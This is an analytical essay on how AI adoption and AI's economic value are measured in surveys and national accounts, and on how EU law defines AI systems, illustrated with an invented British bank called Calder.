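More detailed questions also show that a firm can answer yes while using AI for very little. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer functions. The most common are sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Bonney and colleagues report that the most common tasks are writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analyzing documents (47%). An adoption rate counts a firm that uses a chatbot to polish its letters the same as one that uses AI in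 all 15 functions.

Like the grid of applications and techniques, lists of uses grow too long. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in the worker survey. Workers wouldn't answer questions about thousands of possible tasks, so the survey first asks for their occupation and then asks about only the ten most important tasks in that occupation.

This works partly because the list comes from a classification of jobs, not of AI. If someone finds a new way to use AI in nursing, the nurse's ten tasks stay the same and only the answers change. The method misses AI used in tasks outside the ten, and it depends on workers recognizing generative AI when they use it. To help them, the survey defines it as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and names products such as ChatGPT. This functional definition is easy to apply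 to a chatbot but harder to apply to a word processor that finishes one's sentences.

### The latest rate and the break in the series

While the question's wording stayed the same, the Census rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, 2026. The question then changed again. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. Willison reports that since October 19 the Census Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI.

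The rate was 24.2% in the first survey with this wording and 25.0% in the second, which covers the two weeks to November 1 and is the latest in Kent Applied's table. The new name therefore seems to have made little difference, although the rate sometimes moves by more than a point between surveys, which could hide a small effect. The examples also changed, from mostly techniques and functions, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to mostly applications, such as forecasting, pricing and quality control. An unfamiliar name might have lowered the rate while more recognizable examples raised it. Still, the rate changed far less with the new name than it did when the survey changed which uses counted.

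Other measures from 2026 are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 55.9% and explains that it covers businesses whose transactions go through the payments company Ramp, not all US businesses. Payment records don't depend on how anyone reads a question, but they miss free chatbots and AI built into other software, and someone still has to decide which products are AI. They also can't make up for the lack of good official data on the value of AI purchases. Benaich also cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI. More than a third of them worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

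The broader Census question is a better measure of how many firms use AI, but introducing it broke the series. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the first rate, from September 2023, as 3.7%. Dividing 25.0% by 3.7% overstates the growth since then, at almost sevenfold, because the two rates come from different questions. If the broader question would always have found 1.73 times as many users, as it did in November 2025, the 2023 rate becomes 6.4% and adoption has grown about fourfold. If it would instead always have found 7.3 points more, the 2023 rate becomes 11.0% and adoption has slightly more than doubled.

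The published series doesn't show which assumption is better. The increase in November 2025 ranged from 47% to 159% across just five industries, so there is no reason to expect a single correction to hold for two years in which chatbots spread through offices. Even asking both questions for a few months would have measured the difference only at the end of those two years.

Some results can still be compared across the break because the Bureau kept the question the same. Tabarrok notes that the Bureau asked twice how AI had affected a business's total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–2024, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%.

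The break also left at least one argument unresolved. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use among the largest firms appeared to be falling, from about 14% in July to 12% in August in Willison's version. Two months later the Bureau stopped asking that question. Under the new one, the rate for firms of the same size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. This rise doesn't show that the earlier decline was only noise, because large firms could have been using less AI in production while using more of it in their offices, and answers to the new question don't separate that from growth in both.

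## Where AI falls in industry codes and national accounts

To estimate how much AI contributes to an economy, statisticians need amounts of money rather than adoption rates. They usually use the national accounts, the system of figures behind gross domestic product (GDP). The accounts track money by industry and product, and AI is part of many industries and products but mostly isn't listed separately.

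### How industry codes classify a firm

Statistics offices give each business an industry code. The UK's Standard Industrial Classification codes include 64.19 for banks, 29.10 for makers of motor vehicles and 62.01 for computer programming. A business that does several things gets the code of its main activity, usually the one that adds the most value, and its whole workforce and turnover count toward that industry. A carmaker that spends a tenth of its budget on self-driving software is therefore still classified as a carmaker. A company that sells only AI will probably share a code with companies that write payroll software.

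Consider an invented British bank, Calder, which has 2,000 employees and revenue of £800 million. Forty of its engineers work on a system that learns to spot fraudulent payments. In one year Calder spends £10 million on AI:

| What Calder pays for | Cost | Where it appears in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers writing the fraud software | £3m | Investment in software by the banking industry |
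| Research on new ways to detect fraud | £1m | Investment in research and development |
| Servers with graphics chips | £1m | Investment in computer hardware |
| A chatbot subscription from a London company | £2m | A purchased computer service |
| Cloud computing from an American company | £3m | A purchased computer service, imported |

The first three items count as investment because Calder will use the results for years. The last two are running costs. The chatbot subscription still contributes to GDP through the London company's output, but it reduces Calder's own value added. The "software" category would include £3 million of the £10 million Calder spent on AI, combined with the cost of every other program the bank wrote that year.

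The answer also depends on how Calder organizes itself. *Digital and Technologies Economic Statistics* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains that the official business register groups legal units into enterprises, each with some autonomy and its own industry code. If Calder moved its 40 engineers into a subsidiary that ran its own affairs, they would probably be counted under computer programming instead of banking, even if their work stayed the same.

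Economists who want a quick figure for AI often look at the industries where AI companies tend to be. The UK economy grew by 0.4% in the second quarter of 2026, and information and communication contributed almost half of that growth. According to RYT9's *กระแส AI บูมหนุนเศรษฐกิจอังกฤษ ภาคเทคฯ โตแรง-ลงทุนคอมพิวเตอร์พุ่ง* (2026), a Thai news report, output in computer programming, consultancy and related activities, which includes AI firms, rose 3.7%. BNN Bloomberg's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy’s performance* (2026) called the data the clearest sign yet that Britain was benefiting from AI.

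That growth rate covers the whole industry, however. Suppose its non-AI firms grew by 2%. If AI firms made up a tenth of the industry, they must have grown by 19%, but if they made up three tenths, they grew by less than 8%. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles UK GDP, has the same problem. Young (2026), in *UK economy grows 0.7 per cent in third quarter*, reports that the ONS named AI and cloud firms among the drivers of the fastest growth in over two years. Statisticians can see that particular companies did well, but not how much of the 0.7% growth came from AI.

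### What the 2025 accounts change

Countries compile their national accounts under shared rules, the System of National Accounts. UK GDP still follows the 2008 version. The 2008 rules count software and research as assets but don't explicitly mention AI, according to the ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. The 2025 version classifies AI as a distinct type of software and also treats data as an asset, according to *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025).

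Separating AI from other software shouldn't change GDP, because AI was already part of the software total. Calder's £3 million would move from the general software line to a narrower one for AI.

The people drafting the new rules had to decide whether AI was a machine or a program. A paper on the UN Statistics Division's website uses the example of a self-driving car. If AI included machines, the whole car might count as AI, which would imply that its main purpose was to reason rather than to move people and goods. The paper suggests limiting AI to software. This is sensible for cars, but it goes against Baily and colleagues' advice to include hardware. Under a software-only definition, Calder's AI investment would fall if a chip took over part of its fraud program.

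The UN Statistics Division's summary of the consultation replies reports less agreement on whether to show AI separately within software. Some respondents said it would be difficult in practice to tell AI from other software, and some wanted it made clear that countries could leave the detail out. If many countries leave it out, the new category won't help much with international comparisons, which are one of the main reasons for having shared rules.

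Treating data as an asset does affect GDP. Under the 2008 rules, the cost of arranging records in a database counted as investment, but the cost of producing them didn't. Suppose Calder spends another £500,000 on staff who label old payments as honest or fraudulent, so that its program can learn from them. The drafters proposed leaving the cost of such training data out of the value of AI that a firm builds for itself, presumably because it would already count as data. Ten respondents disagreed, largely because they expected the data and the AI to be hard to separate. Calder's AI would be valued at £3 million under the proposal and £3.5 million without it, and a statistician could mistakenly count the £500,000 twice, once as data and once as AI.

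Coyle and Poquiz see a deeper problem with valuing data at cost, the method the 2025 rules recommend. The same training data can become more valuable as models improve, so its value depends partly on the value of the models' output. A bank's payment records, for example, may have cost almost nothing to collect and still be the most valuable part of its fraud-detection system. Valuing data at cost is still the most feasible method at present, because firms rarely sell such data and there are few market prices to use instead.

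### The UK's planned AI account

On September 21, 2026, the ONS set out a plan for an AI thematic account, a set of figures drawn from the national accounts around a single theme. The account will follow the core principles of the national accounts, so its figures should be compatible with GDP. The plan contains no official statistics. The ONS says AI is increasingly understood to be a general-purpose technology, but that its poor visibility in economic statistics makes its effect hard to isolate.

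The ONS starts from products and has identified several categories it considers relevant to AI, giving reasons for each. Starting from products has an advantage over starting from firms, because a chatbot subscription is the same product whether a bank or a bakery buys it, and AI software sold by a carmaker can count as software even though the firm's industry code is for cars.

But a category can be relevant to AI and still consist mostly of other things. Computer services, for instance, include Calder's chatbot along with a lot of website maintenance. Consumer goods have the same problem. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) found that market data don't usually distinguish AI products from others, and that people confuse "AI" with "smart". A smart kettle that turns itself on at a set time may contain only a timer and a wireless connection.

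Tourism statistics offer one way to deal with mixed products. Restaurants serve both tourists and local people, so statisticians estimate the share of restaurant meals that tourists buy. The same method would give AI a value of

$$A = \sum_p s_p Q_p$$

where $Q_p$ is the value of product category $p$ and $s_p$ is the share of it that is AI. The accounts already supply $Q_p$, so the definition of AI matters only through $s_p$, but it matters a lot there. If a country produced £50 billion of computer services, an AI share of 4% would give £2 billion and a share of 12% would give £6 billion. It is also much easier to find out whether a diner is a tourist than whether a piece of accounting software is AI.

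The ONS lists five kinds of problem: conceptual, definitional, data, residency and economic ownership. The last two would remain even if everyone agreed on what AI was. Residency matters because GDP covers production by businesses based in the country. When a British firm uses a model that runs on an American company's servers abroad, the firm benefits in Britain but most of the production happens elsewhere. Coyle and Poquiz add that a single AI system may rely on data centers in several countries, which makes it hard to assign the investment to any one country.

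The economic owner of an asset is the party that bears its risks and receives its rewards. When a London laboratory trains a model for its American parent company, the national accounts can record the work in two ways depending on which company is the economic owner, even if the engineers, the model and the money are the same. If the laboratory is the owner, Britain has invested in an AI asset. If the parent is, Britain has exported research, and the asset belongs in the American accounts.

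### Lists of companies instead of codes

The British government also works around the codes by deciding company by company which ones count as AI companies. Its annual *Artificial Intelligence sector study* now covers 2022 to 2025. According to the *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), the consultancy Perspective Economics and its partners used language models to search websites, news, social media and official sources for AI companies. DSIT's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex*, written for an earlier edition, describes manual checks of companies' revenue, employment, location and classification.

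The researchers found 5,862 AI companies in 2024, up 58% in a year, with AI revenue of £23.9 billion, up 68%. They counted only companies that develop AI products or services, excluding those that just use AI made by others. They acknowledge that this distinction has become harder to draw as more companies build products on other companies' models. Calder would be excluded while it kept its fraud system for its own use, but could reasonably be included if it sold the system to another bank.

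The study divides the companies into dedicated and diversified ones. A dedicated company gets most of its revenue from its own AI products, services or hardware, and the researchers count everything it does as AI. A diversified company sells AI as part of a broader business, and they count only part of its revenue. In 2024 there were 3,292 dedicated and 2,570 diversified companies.

| AI revenue | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2022–2024 |
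|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated companies | £5.2bn | £4.5bn | £4.9bn | −6% |
| Diversified companies | £5.4bn | £9.7bn | £19.0bn | +252% |
| Total | £10.6bn | £14.2bn | £23.9bn | +125% |

Whether the British AI sector boomed therefore depends on which companies one counts. Computer Weekly's *UK AI sector balloons by 85% to 5,800 companies* reports a minister's statement that the sector had grown 150 times faster than the economy since 2022. Over the same two years, the revenue of the companies that mainly sell AI fell slightly. By the study's estimate, however, their value added (roughly revenue minus what a company buys from others) rose by 83% in 2024, to £2.2 billion.

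Industry codes group companies by main activity, so a new code for AI would cover roughly the dedicated companies, which had 21% of the revenue in the table. It would miss the other 79%, as well as all the AI that firms like Calder build for themselves.

The figure for diversified companies is much less certain, because few of them report AI revenue separately. The researchers use web data to estimate the share of a company's employees who work on AI, then count the same share of its revenue as AI revenue. If Calder sold its fraud system to other banks for £3 million a year, its 40 engineers would be 2% of its staff, so the method would count 2% of its £800 million revenue, or £16 million, as AI revenue. If the researchers estimated 60 AI workers instead of 40, the figure would rise to £24 million with no change in sales.

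Diversified companies had about £340,000 of AI revenue per AI worker, and dedicated companies about £160,000. Because this method assigns each AI worker the firm's average revenue per employee, the difference could mean that diversified companies are better at selling AI, or just as well that many of them have high revenue per employee from other products.

DSIT's newer statistics, which cover 107,082 digital and technology companies, have the same problem at the level of enterprises. The business register records revenue by enterprise, and an enterprise can contain several companies, so DSIT divides the revenue equally among them. If Calder were one enterprise with four companies, only one of which belonged on the list, DSIT would assign that company £200 million of revenue. DSIT acknowledges that the equal split is unlikely to be right and that its effects could be large. It also warns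 that most company lists cover only firms with websites, and that changes to the lists make years hard to compare.

### How much of the growth is relabelling

A list drawn from websites depends on how companies describe themselves. The UK government study says the rise in revenue "inevitably includes an element of product and service relabelling", for example from data analytics to AI, but the researchers still see the increase as a sign that companies across the economy are developing AI. They tightened their criteria for 2024 because so many firms had started mentioning AI in their marketing, and this change should have removed some of the weakest cases.

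They don't estimate how much of the growth is relabelling, but some of their other figures help to gauge it. The 2,116 companies that stayed on the list from 2022 to 2024 increased their AI revenue from £9.2 billion to £15.4 billion, which accounts for £6.2 billion of the total increase of £13.3 billion. The remaining £7.1 billion, or 53%, came from changes in which companies were on the list.

Start-ups can't account for most of this, because all the companies with fewer than 50 employees, old and new, had only £1.6 billion of AI revenue in 2024. Most of the £7.1 billion must have come from bigger companies joining the list, many of them already well established. The number of large companies rose from 159 to 320 in 2024, and the newcomers included Fujitsu and the London Stock Exchange Group. The researchers attribute the arrival of 165 large firms partly to new AI services and partly to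 the firms' more frequent references to AI. The £7.1 billion therefore includes revenue from new products as well as relabelled work. The total amount of relabelling could still be higher than £7.1 billion, because companies already on the list could also have started calling more of their work AI.

Relabelling doesn't necessarily make the 2024 figure too high, either. Suppose a company has sold the same neural network program for fraud detection since 2015 but first called it AI in 2024. The program was AI from the start by almost any definition based on techniques. The company should therefore have been on the 2022 list, and adding it in 2024 exaggerates growth since 2022 but makes the total more accurate. If the program is an ordinary regression, adding the company makes the total more accurate only if regression counts as AI.

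### Measuring tasks or counting money

Coyle and Poquiz think better categories won't be enough, mainly because a general-purpose technology changes how firms work as well as what they buy and sell. They compare AI to the steam engine. If national accounts had existed in the early 19th century, they would have shown rising purchases of steam engines and rising output of cotton, but not the move from home workshops to factories. Seeing that move would have required counting new factories and textile workers in towns.

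They also point out that much AI reaches users without a separate sale. Firms get it as part of search engines and office software, where it looks at most like an improvement in quality, and existing surveys tend to lump AI purchases with other software. Many people pay nothing. In May 2025, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than 4% of users were paying for that service. The household side of the accounts would record nothing for the rest.

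Coyle and Poquiz therefore want statistics based more on tasks and outcomes. Labor force surveys could ask what tasks people do, how long they take and which technologies they use, and statisticians could compare the answers with time-use data and employers' records. At Calder, such statistics might show changes that would not appear in the table of its spending. A task measure might show that checking a suspicious payment now takes five minutes instead of 20, and an outcome measure might show that the bank loses less to fraud.

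Another approach is to accept the gaps and track what can already be counted, mainly AI developers' revenue and investment in data centers. These figures come out often and don't require asking firms whether they use AI. Allen's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) uses publicly available data to assess AI's impact. Coyle and Poquiz are open to this kind of evidence. They suggest electricity output as a useful indicator of AI use and would like agencies to collect data on the AI services that firms buy.

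Developers' revenue would include Calder's £2 million chatbot subscription but not the software Calder wrote for itself or free use of AI. It can also count the same money twice. If the chatbot company pays £1 million of Calder's £2 million to another AI developer to use its model, the two developers have a combined revenue of £3 million, although Calder spent only £2 million.

Investment figures mix AI with other digital spending. According to City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned*, the ONS estimates that British business investment in digital infrastructure rose from £6.3 billion in 2019 to about £11.6 billion in 2024. That includes data centers, but also cables and the software that runs IT systems, and data centers store family photographs as well as running AI. Some of the money also goes abroad, so building a £100 million data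 center with £60 million of imported equipment adds only about £40 million to GDP.

Broader investment figures are even harder to interpret. *AI and growth* (Allas, 2026) finds that British business investment grew by 3.7% a year after inflation in the two years to mid-2026, up from 0.5% a year in the previous two years. Allas concludes that official data give some sign that AI contributed to the recovery but don't confirm it. Even a perfect figure for AI investment would measure only what firms spent, so an idle data center would count the same as an equally expensive one that doctors used every day.

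Revenue and investment are clearly the better guide to how much demand AI is creating now, since minutes saved at Calder don't measure the construction of data centers. Coyle and Poquiz have the stronger case on productivity. But tasks are difficult to add up, because 15 minutes saved on a suspicious payment and 15 minutes saved on a medical scan have different values, and expressing those values in money requires the kind of prices that free and embedded AI lack. Outcomes also have many causes, and Calder's losses might have fallen because criminals moved to a bank with weaker checks.

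The best way to separate AI from those other causes would be to introduce the fraud system in some of Calder's offices before others and compare them. Researchers could do this without defining AI, because they would only have to name the system. They would need a definition to combine the result with those from other firms into a figure for the whole economy, because they would have to decide which of the systems were AI.

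## How laws define an AI system

Lawmakers can't leave doubtful cases open as easily as statisticians can. The best-known attempt to define AI in law is the European Union's AI Act. The first proposal, in 2021, defined AI by a list of techniques. The version adopted in 2024 defines it by function instead, and a list of uses determines most of the duties.

### From a list of techniques to inference

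Before the Act, policy documents often defined AI by comparing it with human thinking or behavior, while AI researchers favored definitions based on what a system technically does. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) found this difference when they surveyed researchers and reviewed published policy documents for *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*. They argued that comparisons with humans fit hypothetical future technologies better than the ones already in use, so lawmakers who relied on such comparisons might neglect present harms. That was a fair worry in 2020, but since ChatGPT, a definition based on human-like behavior would cover many more of the systems people use every day.

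Researchers and policymakers in the United States still differ, at least over AI's risks. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that the risks in the reports of 18 state AI committees only partly matched those researchers had identified.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, avoided comparisons with humans in its 2021 proposal. It defined an AI system as software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that humans set, and that developers built with at least one technique from an annex. The annex had three groups:

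- machine learning, including deep learning
- approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods

This covers every column of the grid of applications and techniques. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales would have counted, because it uses a statistical approach to make a prediction. The Commission also wanted the power to update the annex as techniques changed, which would have kept the list current but also let the Commission change the whole law's reach without new legislation.

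The member countries' governments wanted clearer criteria for telling AI from ordinary software. In December 2022 they agreed on a version that removed the annex, kept machine learning and logic-based approaches in the definition itself, and dropped statistics. The European Parliament also dropped the list, and in June 2023 it chose wording close to that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

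The OECD's 2019 definition described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. The OECD revised this definition in November 2023, and the final EU AI Act follows three of the changes almost word for word. The revision added "content" to the outputs, which made it clearer that generative AI was included. It also allowed objectives to be implicit, because a language model that learned by predicting words can answer legal questions without anyone having programmed that objective. Finally, it made inference central by defining an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Sharing this wording also helps firms that sell in several countries, as long as those countries interpret it the same way.

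### What the wording requires

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, divide the definition into seven elements.

| Element | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | The system runs on hardware and software, which could include a quantum or even a biological computer |
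| Autonomy | It can produce some output without a person controlling every step |
| Adaptiveness | Nothing, because a system "may" keep learning after its release but doesn't have to |
| Objectives | It works toward a goal, which the developer may have stated or which may only be apparent from its behavior |
| Inference | It infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | It produces predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or something similar |
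| Influence | Its outputs can affect a physical or virtual environment |

Payroll software meets nearly all of these criteria. It runs on a computer, calculates everyone's pay without a clerk, has the goal of paying the right amounts, and changes people's bank balances. Inference is therefore almost the only criterion that separates AI from other software.

In the everyday sense, payroll software also infers pay from hours and wage rates. The European Commission avoids counting such software as AI by reading "infers how to" in the EU AI Act as referring to how developers build a system. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, lists machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge as the techniques that make such inference possible. It also excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined only by people.

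These are the first two groups from the 2021 annex. The EU removed the list from the definition, but readers still need most of it to understand what "infers" means. Economists' functional definitions had a similar problem, because "prediction" covered too much until someone added a condition about learning from data.

### The simple methods that the guidelines leave out

The European Commission also describes four kinds of system that it considers outside the definition, even though some can infer in a narrow way.

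| Kind of system | Example | Main reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimization | A program that predicts network traffic to allocate a satellite's bandwidth | It speeds up or approximates an established method |
| Basic data processing | A database search for everyone who bought a product last month | It follows fixed instructions and learns nothing |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a formula | It applies predefined rules and may adapt less well than systems that learn |
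| Simple prediction | A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average | A basic statistical rule can perform as well |

Most of these exclusions are sensible, and few people would want a law on AI to cover database searches. But the reasons given for the exclusions are less convincing than the examples.

The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression under mathematical optimization, and say that although such models can infer, they don't go beyond basic data processing. But the guidelines later define basic data processing as work without learning at any stage. Regression learns its weights from data, so it doesn't fit that definition.

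The Commission adds that long-established use can be a sign that a system does only basic data processing. This comes close to writing the AI effect into official guidance. Banks were already using neural networks to detect card fraud in the 1990s. If long use is evidence that a method isn't AI, that evidence gets stronger every year even if the method doesn't change.

The guidelines' treatment of older AI is also hard to follow. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, which would include MYCIN, and they list search among the logic-based techniques. Yet they exclude the chess program, and the same reasoning would probably exclude Deep Blue. Neither age nor a lack of learning can explain the difference, because MYCIN is about two decades older than Deep Blue and learned nothing from data. The guidelines also mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining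 how these differ from the expert systems that count as AI.

The Commission could reply that it never meant the guidelines to settle every case. It tells readers not to apply the definition mechanically and says no exhaustive list of included or excluded systems is possible. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its February 2025 announcement, the Commission also promised to update the guidelines as new cases arose. This makes errors easier to correct, but a firm with a borderline product needs an answer before a court has heard a similar case.

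### Three ways to score a borrower

Suppose Calder, the invented British bank, also lends to people in Ireland. The Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU, so it applies to Calder even if the bank's computers are in London. Calder considers three ways of scoring applicants.

The simplest program applies a loan officer's points table. An applicant gets 30 points for owning a home and 20 for five years in the same job, and loses 40 for each missed payment. Calder lends to anyone with at least 30 points, so a homeowner with five years in the same job and one missed payment scores 10 and is refused. People wrote every rule, so this is almost certainly not an AI system. The answer could change if Calder collected hundreds of rules from its loan officers and built an expert system that combined them to reach conclusions. People would still have written the rules, but the program would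 be reasoning from them, and the guidelines don't say how much reasoning is enough.

The second option is a logistic regression, which might estimate the probability of default as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -2 + 1.5m - 0.1y$$

where $m$ is the number of missed payments and $y$ is the number of years in the current job. For someone with one missed payment and five years in the job, $z$ is −1 and the probability is about 27%. No loan officer chose the numbers −2, 1.5 and −0.1. The program found them by fitting the formula to past loans.

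That looks like machine learning from labeled data, which the guidelines treat as AI. One of their examples is fraud detection trained on labeled transactions, with no exception for programs that use regression. But the paragraph that names logistic regression seems to exclude it. The two are consistent if that paragraph covers only systems that speed up technical calculations, such as the satellite program or a weather simulation, and not a regression that judges people. This is probably the better reading, because the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses and logistic regression is the usual method for it. Still, a lender could defend the other reading in good faith.

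Calder could also round the regression's weights and print them as a points table. If this table happened to match the loan officer's exactly, every applicant would get the same score from either one. But because the Commission looks at how developers built a system, the table from the regression might count as AI while the loan officer's wouldn't.

The third option, a neural network trained on the same past loans, is an AI system, though one exclusion leaves a small doubt. The guidelines exclude any system whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can match, and a neural network for credit scoring may not do much better than a regression. But the Commission's examples of such rules are mostly averages, so it probably didn't mean to exclude a network that only matches a regression.

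### How a list of uses narrows the definition

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's counting as AI has few consequences by itself. The European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, and the heavier duties depend on what a system is for.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product that needs an independent safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Otherwise, its use must be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties.

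Annex III lists evaluating a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Calder's neural network for loans would therefore be high-risk, while its network for suspicious payments wouldn't be under that entry, even if the two had identical designs. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk uses, the draft limits the credit entry to essential services, which include mortgages and basic bank accounts but not premium credit cards. If Calder used one network for both mortgages and premium cards, only the mortgage use would be high-risk.

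A listed system can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so it wouldn't help Calder.

The list of uses can correct a definition that is too broad, but not one that is too narrow. If the definition takes in a sales dashboard, little happens, because sales dashboards aren't on the list. Calder would have to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that covers all AI systems, but Osborne Clarke's text shows that it wouldn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. If the definition leaves out regression, however, the credit entry in Annex III doesn't bring it back, because the annex covers only AI systems. A law built this way therefore works better with a definition that is somewhat too broad than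 with one that is too narrow. The Commission's exclusion of simple methods reduces firms' burden less than it seems to, and risks leaving out some of the systems the list was meant to catch.

### Changing the list, and the rules in late 2026

The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law, but only if the use falls within the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Parliament and the governments have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission could probably add software that ranks tenants for landlords, since essential services are already one of the areas. Companion chatbots for lonely people don't seem to fit any area, so adding them would take a new law.

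The Commission had wanted this flexibility for its list of techniques. It does less harm in a list of uses, because adding a use affects the firms that use AI that way and does not change the basic definition.

The rules for Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from August 2, 2028. The amendments didn't change the definition of an AI system or the uses in Annex III, but they narrowed what counts as a safety component. A feature that only adds convenience or improves performance now makes a system high-risk only if its failure would endanger someone.

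The delay was mainly because the supporting documents weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and the first standard came out only in October 2026. The European Commission was supposed to explain the high-risk categories by February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) didn't appear until May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

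Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could also object to the delay, partly because of how the delay treats existing systems. If Calder starts using its neural network before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design afterward, the high-risk rules won't apply to the network.

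The Omnibus also brought back a list of techniques, in a new annex where it is less likely to cause problems. Some high-risk systems need approval from an outside assessor, and the annex gives codes for the kinds of AI that each assessor is competent to check. One group of codes covers products and biometric uses, and another covers technologies such as symbolic AI, machine learning on text, and generative AI. An assessor can combine codes from both groups, much as WIPO describes a patent by both its technique and its field. The list includes search-based AI, which seems inconsistent with excluding the chess program, and ends with a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. That last code would be useless in a definition of AI because it uses the term "AI" itself, but it works well enough for sorting systems that someone has already classified as AI.

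### Regulating techniques or uses

Whether a law defines AI by technique or by use also affects what it requires firms to do. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) recommend that lawmakers target uses and impacts, and use technical criteria sparingly. They observe that systems for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening differ technically but all help to make decisions about people. These systems therefore raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, and one set of rules can cover them.

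Technical criteria are easier to measure, but Wang and colleagues consider them poor proxies for harm. They can also encourage evasion. If a law covered only neural networks, Calder could train one, fit a large table of rules to imitate its decisions, and use the table instead. It would refuse loans to the same people for much the same reasons, but the law would no longer apply.

This isn't always a bad result. According to the Omnibus, the high-risk rules are meant to address bias, unpredictable behavior, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. Some of these risks depend on the technique. If Calder replaced its neural network with a short points table, applicants could see why they had been refused, although the table could be just as biased. Regression falls in between, since anyone can read its weights but it can learn an unintended bias from past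 loans. Technique is therefore somewhat relevant to a law that targets opacity, but much less relevant to one that targets discrimination.

Firms can also try to evade rules about uses. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a software company could sell a general tool for predicting which customers will pay and state that it isn't for assessing creditworthiness. The Act partly closes this gap. If a bank repurposes the tool for that high-risk use, the bank takes on the provider's legal responsibilities.

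The Omnibus goes further with a new ban, which has applied since December 2, 2026, on systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such images. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce them if the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions, so a provider can't avoid the ban simply by naming a different purpose.

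If the use matters more than the technique, lawmakers could also write rules that don't mention AI. EU data protection law already restricts decisions that seriously affect people and rest solely on automated processing, whatever the technique. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A program that applied Calder's points table could therefore fall under that law without being AI. The disadvantage is that rules designed for the special risks of AI, such as unpredictable behavior, would serve no purpose for a points table.

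Luccioni and LaCroix go further and argue that policy meant to govern AI will necessarily fail if "AI" doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies. They point out that legal texts variously regulate systems that infer outputs, systems that use statistical procedures for cognitive tasks, and automated decision-making tools in general. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because laws often govern mixed classes. Food law covers bread, fish and vitamin pills, which have little in common except that people consume them, and it has separate rules for the ones with special risks. The Act similarly has separate rules for the uses it lists. Their argument is more convincing against a law that puts the same duties on everything it defines as AI.

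A more serious objection to regulating uses, that it acts late, is only partly true of the Act. A developer has to meet the high-risk requirements before selling the system or putting it into service, so the rules affect development even though the harm would appear in use. If past discrimination has distorted Calder's loan data, the bank has to deal with that before using the network to assess applicants.

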